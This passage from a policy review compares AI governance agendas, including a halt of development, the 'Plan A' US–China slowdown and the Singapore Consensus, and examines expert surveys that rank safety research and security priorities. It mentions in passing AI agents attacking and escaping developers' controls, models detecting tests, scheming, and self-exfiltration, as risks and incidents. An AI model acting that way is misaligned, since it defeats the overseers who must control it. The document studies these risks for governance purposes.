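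- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.
- In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
- In "Light-Touch", companies continue much as they do today, with little government intervention.
- In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

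Barnett and Scher rated each scenario for four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war, and lasting authoritarian rule or another irreversible, harmful outcome. They rated the halt low on the first three and medium on the last. They rated the national project high on everything except misuse, and Light-Touch high on loss of control and misuse. They concluded that only the halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, so questions about how to build an off switch come first.

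These ratings are their own judgements, and they depend on the belief that nobody will learn to control superintelligence in time. A reader who doubts that has less reason to prefer the halt. Barnett and Scher argue that even such a reader should want the off switch, because being able to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and international instability, and a government that has the switch need not use it. But institutions that could stop AI development everywhere would be very powerful, and Fist and colleagues warn in their fifth criterion against powers open to misuse.

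The agenda is also hard to turn into a work plan. Its questions range from what compute governments would need to monitor during a halt to how they should respond to an AI emergency, and Barnett and Scher admit that many are one or two steps away from a well-defined project. The team has since chosen a direction, and MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research.

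In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a timetable for a similar bargain in *AI 2040*. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisions by the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The agreement has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed to the plan, describes how:

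1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The planners estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.

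From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. They would pause in the mid-2030s, once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

The plan is to move as fast as safety allows, because delay is also dangerous. Arms control agreements tend to break down. For example, Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The planners estimate that a country using the hidden 1.5% of chips could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also let people train dangerous AI on ever smaller machines, until inspectors could not find them all.

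All of this depends on an agreement that nobody has negotiated yet. Astral Codex Ten places the agreement in the late 2020s and estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare, which leaves little time.

Plan A would do harm if its premise were wrong. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi says the loudest objection, and what he thinks may also be the best, is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should sacrifice much to delay it. Astral Codex Ten replies that if AI progress turns out to be slow, none of this matters much. But putting nearly all the world's AI chips under the supervision of two governments would matter a great deal even if superintelligence never arrived.

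### Agendas for a wider range of harms

Other agendas begin with what many parties can accept. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed after a meeting in May 2026. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from government institutes, universities and campaign groups. They looked for technical research that serves everyone with little or no loss of competitive advantage. This rule favours subjects on which rivals can cooperate and leaves little room for disputed questions such as who should slow down.

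The Singapore Consensus sorts its priorities by policy area: cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), and loss of control. For biology, the priorities include studies of how much AI increases an attacker's abilities. For loss of control, they include tests that still work when a model can detect them.

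The contributors also judged that research is no longer the main constraint in child safety. They consider the science comparatively mature and think the problem is adoption. Developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so another study of how to detect abusive images may achieve less than getting companies to use the detectors they already have.

Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* has a broader audience of legislators, companies and civil society. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings these groups together, drew on a committee of 20 people from organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the OECD and the BBC. It looked for openings in the year's calendar of summits and rules. Its priorities are:

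- oversight of AI agents;
- better documentation and public reporting;
- shared international baselines;
- protection of human voices and trustworthy information;
- public understanding of AI and help for workers;
- clearer national aims for AI sovereignty, meaning how far a country should depend on foreign AI.

The agenda does not mention human extinction. Documentation is the only task it explicitly argues is tractable, on the grounds that work already under way makes it easier in 2026. Many of its suggested steps, such as deepening the understanding of liability, are too general for anyone to estimate their cost.

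Partnership on AI has also looked for low-regret measures on jobs. Its *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations mapped two very different economic futures, then worked backwards to identify actions worth taking in 2026 in either case.

Critics of the industry and of superintelligence forecasts would choose different priorities. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) treats the power of a few technology companies as the central problem. It favours organised labour and strict rules that do not rely on companies' assurances. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. They oppose efforts to stop AI capabilities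 from spreading because they think such efforts would be hard to enforce and would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

### The candidates compared

In the table, "main" means the subject is one of the agenda's principal recommendations or lines of research. "Part" means it comes up within something else, and a dash means it is not among the agenda's main concerns.

| Candidate priority | Fist and colleagues | Barnett and Scher | Casper and Mindermann | Partnership on AI | AI Futures Project |
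|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | Main | Main | – | – | Main |
| Standards and audits | Main | Part | Part | Main | Part |
| Transparency about automated AI research | Main | Part | Part | – | Main |
| Government expertise | Main | – | – | Part | Part |
| Security of model weights | Main | Main | – | – | Part |
| Incident reporting | Part | – | Part | – | – |
| Whistleblower protection | Part | – | – | – | Part |
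| Resilience | Main | Part | Main | Part | – |
| Diplomacy | Main | Main | Part | Main | Main |
| Concentration of power | Part | Part | – | Part | Part |

Diplomacy and standards appear in all five agendas. Compute monitoring is a main priority in three, all of which focus mainly on very capable AI and the race to build it. Four raise concentration of power as a concern, but none makes it a main priority.

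### Finding out what developers are doing

Transparency about automated AI research would give outsiders regular figures on how much of a developer's research is done by AI and how much this has sped up progress. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the evidence now comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Fist and colleagues list dozens of useful measures, including how often people review work delegated to AI, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and how a company divides its compute between research and customers. Researchers could begin by drafting a short common template for reporting a few of these measures.

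Fist and colleagues would leave most such disclosure voluntary and legally require only information about risk management. This avoids forcing companies to reveal trade secrets, but it may leave disclosure as patchy as CSET describes. Plan A goes much further, with "total research transparency" among its four principles, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even complete figures might be hard to interpret, as the disagreement between Anthropic's and Epoch's measurements suggests.

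Incident reporting rules would require developers to tell the authorities when their AI caused serious harm or escaped their controls. Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack by its agents in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models they use only internally. A useful first project would be to draft definitions of a reportable incident and test them on the known cases from 2026. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, so those that monitor their systems closely may look worse than those that do not.

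Whistleblower protection helps when a company conceals a problem or fails to recognise it. SB 53 already protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to the public. Lawyers could start by listing the warnings that neither SB 53 nor the bill would cover, such as an employee's concern about research that is legal and has not yet harmed anyone. Protection costs little, but it works only if an employee knows about the danger, decides to speak and finds someone able to act. Even with legal protection, an employee may stay silent for fear of losing a career in a small industry.

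This information is useful only if the government has the expertise to interpret it. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government. Their think tank had earlier proposed a staff of 184. They consider CAISI's independence and access more important than its size, and want it to have direct contact with a senior official. A small first step would be to place CAISI staff inside frontier developers, where they could follow major research projects and see how the companies manage risk.

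Money may not be enough, however. The government has to compete with AI companies for specialists, and staff who work alongside a company for years may come to share its outlook. A larger budget also cannot guarantee the trust of rival parties, industry, the public and other governments, all of which Fist and colleagues say an authority would need to manage very rapid progress.

### Limiting the damage

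A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Fist and colleagues report that well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal weights from AI companies. They want government and industry to agree on guidelines for meeting the two highest of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and to test those guidelines in a government facility. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a full-size version $277–345 million.

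Better security would not keep a model's abilities exclusive for long. Competitors can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Casper and Mindermann cite estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Security may also conflict with compute monitoring. Fist and colleagues note that some verification equipment would give attackers another way into a data centre, and recommend separate pilot facilities for security and monitoring.

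Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm from AI. The Singapore Consensus added it as a fourth main research area in 2026, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. Fist and colleagues propose giving defenders of critical infrastructure free compute and AI tools to find and repair flaws in open-source software. They estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. For biology, they want DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and they propose spending $80 million a year on a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers and patients. Either the software repairs or the DNA screening could begin as a pilot.

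The case for resilience as a low-regret investment is strong, since hospitals need secure computers and early warning of epidemics anyway. The case for relying on resilience alone is weaker. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up with attack in fields such as biological weapons. Fist and colleagues agree that biology favours the attacker, because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment, which take longer to build. They acknowledge that AI's measured effect on novices was not statistically significant as of mid-2025, but argue for starting now because defences take time to build.

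### Diplomacy and the concentration of power

The agendas that recommend diplomacy propose very different goals for it. Partnership on AI wants governments to recognise one another's audits, and Casper and Mindermann want scientists to share safety research. MIRI wants a ban on dangerous training runs. Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). Fist and colleagues suggest a modest start, with the United States using its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines and discuss which verification methods each side would accept. They cite the voluntary safety commitments that both American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

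An ambitious agreement would have to settle who gains from it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China with access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *AI 2040*, a critical essay subtitled "Is it Actually a Deal?", objects that Plan A explains in detail how the parties would monitor each other's compute but gives them no procedure for making decisions. For example, the two governments might agree to raise the capability limit together and then disagree about whether the next level was safe. These objections count more against Plan A than against joint guidelines, which require far fewer concessions but would also achieve less.

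Concentration of power is the least developed candidate. Fist and colleagues worry that a company that automates its research could keep its best models for itself and gain a large advantage in business, hacking or persuasion. They cite the Dutch East India Company, which killed, enslaved or expelled most of the people of the Banda Islands in the 17th century to obtain a monopoly on nutmeg. None of their 23 recommendations addresses the problem directly, and it appears only in their fifth criterion, as something for other policies to avoid. Researchers could start by asking how large the gap between a company's internal and public models would have to be before someone should intervene. Fist and colleagues include that gap in their transparency list.

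Choosing a remedy is harder, because power taken from one group usually goes to another. Plan A would curb the companies by having two governments supervise almost all AI chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. A state takeover would replace one concentration of power with a larger one. The AI Now Institute's preference for organised labour avoids this problem, but unions have no more access to a secret research programme than the public does.

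### How much agreement is worth

When several agendas recommend the same measure, their agreement is stronger evidence that the measure is useful if the writers reached their conclusions independently. Suppose an agenda is twice as likely to recommend a useful measure as a useless one, and a reader starts with even odds that a given measure is useful. Three independent recommendations raise the odds to eight to one, a probability of 89%. If all three writers took the idea from the same source, their recommendations count as one, and the probability is 67%.

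The published agendas are only partly independent of one another. Three members of Partnership on AI's committee, Rumman Chowdhury, Sebastian Hallensleben and Elham Tabassi, also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, as did two Partnership on AI representatives. Fist and colleagues based their transparency categories partly on CSET's report. Astral Codex Ten's writer helped with Plan A and has recommended grants to organisations developing the verification technology it relies on. The agendas' readers overlap too. Clark (2026) passed on the Institute for Progress's recommendations in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, and they would affect his own company, Anthropic, among others.

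Agreement is more informative when the writers want different things. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They support verification partly because, without it, governments might have no way to limit dangerous research except by pausing everything. Barnett and Scher support it because they want governments to be able to halt AI development. The two groups would use verification for nearly opposite purposes, so a shared view of the future is unlikely to be the only reason they both support it. Their agreement is good evidence that verification would widen governments' options, but it is no evidence that engineers can build it or that governments would use it well.

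An omission is usually weaker evidence than a recommendation. The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research, so the absence of a whistleblower law from its list is not evidence that its contributors think such a law would fail.

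## What expert surveys rank highest

Each published agenda reflects its writers' choices, but surveying many experts separately can show which priorities they share and where they disagree. Researchers have run several such surveys since 2022. Most cover technical research, computer security or the risks themselves, and few include direct questions about governance.

### Technical research

For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 technical areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate them, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and said how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

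- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76. The top five were:

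| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
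| Tests of hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while the mathematical theory of machine learning ranked near the bottom. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since building a test is more likely than theoretical work to produce "measurable" progress within two years. Some respondents saw drawbacks in the leading areas. One worried that research on emerging abilities would help developers build more dangerous systems, which could cancel out its benefits. Others noted that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with ordinary surveillance, and wanted funders to favour monitoring that governments do not directly control.

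O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and governance, so a funder cannot use their scores to judge whether $10 million would do more good spent on biological testing or on preparing an incident-reporting law. The results are still relevant to governance, because an auditor or regulator can check a model for dangerous abilities only if someone has developed a reliable test.

The survey also identified areas that respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. The summary counts eight of them, while the table in the results lists nine:

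| Research area | What it involves | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limiting who can reach a model, and how | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply-chain integrity | Keeping tampered parts and software out of AI systems | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Mechanisms of reasoning | Finding out how language models reason internally | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing self-exfiltration | Stopping a model from copying itself to outside computers | 4.00 | 2.75 |
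| Weight security | Protecting a model's weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing | Shielding weights and data while a chip is using them | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting tampering | Finding altered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Using AI assistants to help train more capable successors | 4.00 | 3.22 |

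An average of 3 is neutral, so respondents were unsure about these areas rather than dismissive. The $10 million budget in the question also matters, because RAND's estimate of $37–50 million for a proof of concept in weight security suggests that $10 million would be too little to start with. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes of two to five years for this kind of security work.

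Compute monitoring, a main priority in three of the five agendas compared earlier, ranked much lower in this survey. The closest area, hardware-integrated monitoring and verification, scored 12.50 and came 49th of 76. Confidential computing ranked highest of the hardware areas, at 23rd. Data-centre security came 34th, tamper-proof or tamper-evident hardware 48th, and chips that compute on encrypted data 61st. All of these except confidential computing were among the ten areas where respondents disagreed most. For hardware monitoring, the standard deviation was about 1.4 points on each question, which is large on a five-point scale.

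Auditing mechanisms, tests of AI's ability to automate AI research, and methods for limiting the concentration of power have no score because they were among the 29 areas with too few ratings. Their absence from the ranking is not evidence that experts consider them unimportant.

### How easily the order changes

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its average importance rating would have been 4.33 and its score about 18.4 (4.33 × 4.25), which would have moved it down to sixth place. A 4 would have moved it down to third.

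The ranking is more reliable where more people answered. Sixteen respondents rated research on detecting hidden abilities in models, which came sixth with a score of 18.59. If one of them had changed a rating from 5 to 3, that score would have fallen by about 0.5, compared with 2.8 for the top area. But six of the top ten areas had four or fewer ratings for importance.

Rough margins of error support a similar conclusion. The nine people who rated oversight of AI agents agreed unusually closely, but the range within two standard errors of its score, about 17 to 23, still includes the scores of all the top 15 areas. For hardware monitoring, the range is about 7 to 18, which is compatible with any rank from 11th to 73rd. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats respondents as a random sample of experts, which they were not.

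This is partly because the survey covered so many areas. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, about ten each, spread over 105 areas. If they had all rated the same ten areas, each area would have had 53 ratings and a margin of error about a third as wide. Instead, one small group rated biological testing and another rated data-centre security, so a gap between two areas' scores may only mean that one group was more generous.

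The finding that 52 of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable needs similar caution. O'Brien and colleagues read it as broad optimism about what research can achieve, but they recruited mainly people who had written leading papers in each area, and asked them to rate the fields they knew best. People who spend years on a subject usually think it matters and that more money would help. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how many rated their own speciality.

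The scores are best read in broad groups, because they give almost no evidence that the first area is better than the fifth. They do give reasonable evidence that these researchers preferred practical testing to theory, since that pattern appears across many areas and raters.

### Importance against cost

A 2026 study of AI security comes closer to ranking governance projects, because it includes policies and institutions as well as technology. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, report a joint project by RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society attended a workshop and rated the importance of proposed projects. Seven others estimated the effort each would take, and two researchers counted the serious attempts already under way. The team then calculated a second score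 for each of 68 projects:

Cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the new project. The formula assumes that all efforts in an area contribute equally, so a project that joins three others gets a quarter of the credit. "Effort" includes organisational difficulty and the need for coordination as well as money.

The two scores produce very different lists:

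| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Systems for controlling what AI agents may do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Recommendations for reporting security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |
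| Technical standards for AI security | 32.50 | 0.54 |
| Specifications for simulated attacks by top-level experts | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public hub of security guides and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The hub scores about a fifth as high as confidential computing on importance, but roughly a hundred times as high on cost-effectiveness. The published scores imply that effort multiplied by crowding was about 4 for the hub and about 2,000 for confidential computing. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the cost-effective projects as foundations that the field still lacks, while the most important ones tend to need government action, large institutions or deep technical research. Someone with a small budget could reasonably start with the hub. But the hub can only be built once, so a large funder would soon have to consider the harder projects.

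Auditing is the only project in the top ten on both original scores, ranking eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness. Readers could easily miss this because the published list of the ten most cost-effective projects omits auditing, after the team merged some projects and replaced others to balance the two lists.

Irregular's involvement is a reason for caution about that result, because the company sells audits and simulated attacks. Two of its co-founders are among the study's authors, and its staff helped design the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for features of the method that could favour the company. The workshop participants, who supplied the importance scores, came from several sectors. The conflict makes confirmation from a panel with no commercial link more valuable, though it does not show that auditing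 is overrated.

The importance scores also depend heavily on the scale. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5, which the team converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the description attached to each rating. Suppose ten people all rate one project 4, while four of them rate another project 5 and the other six rate it 3. The first project averages higher on the original scale, by 4.0 to 3.8, but the second averages higher on the converted scale, by 40.6 to 10.

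The conversion makes sense because projects can differ in value by factors of ten or more, which an average on a five-point scale hides. Giving the lowest rating a negative value also allows a bad project to count as worse than nothing. But the conversion gives a few enthusiasts a lot of influence. With 14 raters, each person who changed a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by 6.4 points. Two such changes would have moved auditing from eighth place to first.

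The deterrence strategy has the highest score for importance, but participants disagreed about it more than about the average project. Intelligence sharing ranks second with almost the same score, and participants disagreed about it much less, so a cautious funder could prefer it.

The RAND and IAPS panels broadly agreed that confidential computing matters a great deal and will be hard to achieve. Their agreement is some evidence for this because the studies used different questions and formulas. Neither of Gekker and colleagues' top-ten lists includes compute monitoring, although some monitoring schemes would rely on confidential computing.

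### Rankings of risks

The largest recent study asked about dangers instead of projects. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel gives its judgements over several rounds so that points of agreement and disagreement become clearer. For the study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gathered judgements from 272 experts in many countries. According to Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, the panel assessed 24 kinds of risk for the years from 2025 to 2030. The five with the highest expected severity were:

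- AI systems with dangerous capabilities;
- competition between companies or countries;
- AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks;
- the centralisation of power;
- false or misleading information.

The experts estimated that if companies and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five would still have at least a 10% chance. Those five were dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), unemployment and inequality (11%), and the centralisation of power (11%).

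These figures depend on a broad definition of catastrophe, which covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale. A single severe hurricane can cost that much, so a 12% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 12% chance of a million deaths. Surveys are also hard to compare because their thresholds differ. O'Brien and colleagues treated 100 deaths and $10 billion as equivalent, or $100 million per death, while the Delphi study's thresholds work out to $100,000 per death.

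A ranking of risks helps a funder estimate one part of the expected-value formula, how much risk there is to reduce, but not whether a particular project would succeed. The comparison between the two futures is more useful, because it suggests that existing, affordable measures could bring 13 of the risks below 10%. For these, getting companies and governments to act may matter more than new research. The other five are harder to interpret, because researchers may need to find better measures, or there may be no affordable measure that would help much.

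The study strengthens the case for studying the concentration of power more closely. That risk is among the five most severe and among the five that remain after mitigation, yet none of the five agendas compared earlier made it a main priority. Competition also ranks high, because it makes other risks worse. Peter Slattery, one of the study's researchers, told Burnham that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". This fits the argument for verification, which could let rivals slow down together, but the panel did not rate verification or any other specific remedy for competition.

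### What experts want and what they expect

Political feasibility is usually missing from these rankings. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked about it directly in a European study, *Governing rapid technological change*. They used a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreements about policy instead of producing a consensus. In spring 2024 they invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first questionnaire. Nineteen people answered the second, including 12 from the first round, so 29 people took part in total. Most were academics, policymakers or members of think tanks and campaign groups, and very few came from industry.

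The panel rated how desirable and how likely several proposals were. Among panelists, 86% considered strong international institutions for AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28% thought them likely. The gap was similar for new ways for citizens to take part in governing AI. Nearly half wanted governments to severely restrict the largest models for safety reasons within a few years, and about as many thought this unlikely.

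Of the survey results here, the likelihood ratings come closest to measuring the probability of adoption in the expected-value formula, but they concern large outcomes rather than the effect of any one project.

The clearest result came from Ojanen and colleagues, who asked a panel how important six things were for keeping the European Union's AI Act effective as technology changes. Giving enforcement authorities enough resources came first, with 67% of the panel calling it very important. Power to update the rules came second. Standard-setting with industry came fifth, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision before full compliance, came last.

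Four in five panel members also disagreed that EU policy should continue to depend on self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. But the panel rated standards bodies highest as a forum for international cooperation, just ahead of treaties. Together, these results suggest that the experts would support technical standards if a well-funded authority could enforce them. With only one or two industry respondents in each round, the study cannot show whether companies would agree.

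The panel was interested in compute but divided on it. When asked which stage of AI development the EU should prioritize in future rules, members put infrastructure and computing power first by a tiny margin, with an average rating of about 4.1 out of 5. The lowest-rated stage received 3.8. In a separate question, 58% (11 of 19) agreed that the EU should regulate the computing power, chips and infrastructure behind AI. Ojanen and colleagues report this as no consensus because their lowest consensus category starts at 60%, but one more person agreeing would have changed the label. They also point out that rules on compute could become obsolete if developers learn to train capable models more efficiently.

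### Asking about governance directly

The survey closest in purpose to a ranked governance agenda is one of the oldest. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 229 people in the field about 53 intermediate goals for AI governance to find out which they thought worth pursuing, a question that had troubled Muehlhauser a year earlier. Of those asked, 107 (47%) answered, a far higher rate than the 10% that O'Brien and colleagues achieved. However, Rethink Priorities attached conditions to sharing the results, so they can inform private decisions but cannot support a public ranking.

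In GovAI's 2023 survey, 51 people responded to 50 statements about safety and governance practices. O'Brien and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that experts consider testing for dangerous capabilities especially promising. The format works well for identifying practices that almost everyone accepts, but it is less useful for setting priorities, because someone can agree with all 50 statements without saying which one a company with limited staff should adopt first.

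In a survey taken before the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety, attendees named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priority, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. That essay argues that extra effort now does more good through advocacy than through research, and notes that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did. The survey supports this conclusion only weakly, because the top category combines advocacy with governance, and people who chose it may have had governance research in mind.

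No later survey appears to have asked a broad panel to rank governance projects against one another. Such a survey could follow the stages of the formula, asking people who know the science whether the research would succeed and people who know the relevant legislature whether politicians would adopt the result. Existing surveys mostly ask the same people for a single judgement about importance or difficulty, so respondents have to guess at the stages they know least about.

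For the candidates in the published agendas, the coverage is therefore patchy:

| Candidate | O'Brien and colleagues | Gekker and colleagues | Ojanen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | 49th of 76 areas | Not in either top ten | No consensus on regulating compute and chips |
| Standards | Not asked | 8th for cost-effectiveness | 5th of 6 ways to keep the AI Act effective |
| Audits | Too few ratings | 8th for importance, 2nd for cost-effectiveness | Not ranked |
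| Incident reporting | Not asked | 7th for cost-effectiveness | Not ranked |
| Resources for authorities | Not asked | Not in either top ten | 1st of 6 ways to keep the AI Act effective |
| Concentration of power | Too few ratings | Not in either top ten | Named by 55% as a gap in the EU's approach |

The ranks for Gekker and colleagues come from their original scores, before they merged and replaced projects.

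Compute monitoring is the only candidate on which all three panels give some evidence, and none shows strong agreement in its favour. The surveys don't show that experts reject it either, since the IAPS respondents rated it slightly above neutral on both questions and the European question was about regulation in general. But anyone who ranks it first has to rely on other kinds of evidence. Audits and incident reporting look better on cost-effectiveness, but that finding comes from one small panel that considered only security.

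### Who answered, and when

All these surveys drew on people the organisers already knew of or could reach, which affects the results in fairly predictable ways. Among IAPS respondents who described their background, 84% worked in computer science or machine learning and 7% in policy, so they were likely to favour technical tests. At the Summit on Existential Security, the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who thought the danger negligible had little reason to attend. In the European panel, only 18% expected AI to pose extreme risks to society within two decades, and several members worried more about nearer harms than about extinction. The Summit attendees and the European panel would probably rank the same projects quite differently, and surveying more people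 from either group would not remove the difference.

The panels also include people who wrote the agendas, so agreement between the two is not fully independent. For example, Stephen Casper led the work on the Singapore Consensus with Sören Mindermann and also co-wrote the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which has 188 authors.

Survey answers also go out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals (*AI and the Future of National Security*). The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that developers lost control of their models in several incidents after the survey closed, and that she was sure these would have influenced the results. When Mauro (2026) summarised the findings that September in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think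 About Artificial Intelligence*, the answers already predated events that had changed the debate.

Estimates of tractability can go out of date even faster than opinions about danger, because AI can make research cheaper. IAPS respondents put formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system will behave as specified, 54th of 76 areas in early 2025. A year later, Gekker and colleagues thought AI coding agents might let engineers use it more widely and at lower cost. If they are right, formal verification is already becoming easier than it was when respondents rated it, and the $10 million in the IAPS question would buy more proofs now than it would have then.

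Political judgements have a different weakness, since expertise in AI gives little insight into how a parliament will vote. Asking for predictions is one way to find out whose judgement to trust, because events can later confirm or refute them, unlike an importance rating of 4.67. Ojanen and colleagues partly did this, and note that their panel was right to doubt that governments would soon impose severe restrictions on large models.

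## Technical tests of compute monitoring

The IAPS respondents who disagreed widely about hardware monitoring had all answered by March 2025, when hardly anyone had tested it against an operator trying to cheat. Several teams have since run such tests. They can now recognise fairly well what a single chip is doing, but it is harder to show that a company has accounted for all its chips. A monitoring system needs to do both.

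### Why chips are easier to govern than code

The main argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and they compared how easily a government could keep track of each. Compute rated highly on all four of their tests:

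- It is detectable. A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up how many operations each one performs per second.
- Its supply is concentrated. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work.

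Algorithms rated highly on none of the four.

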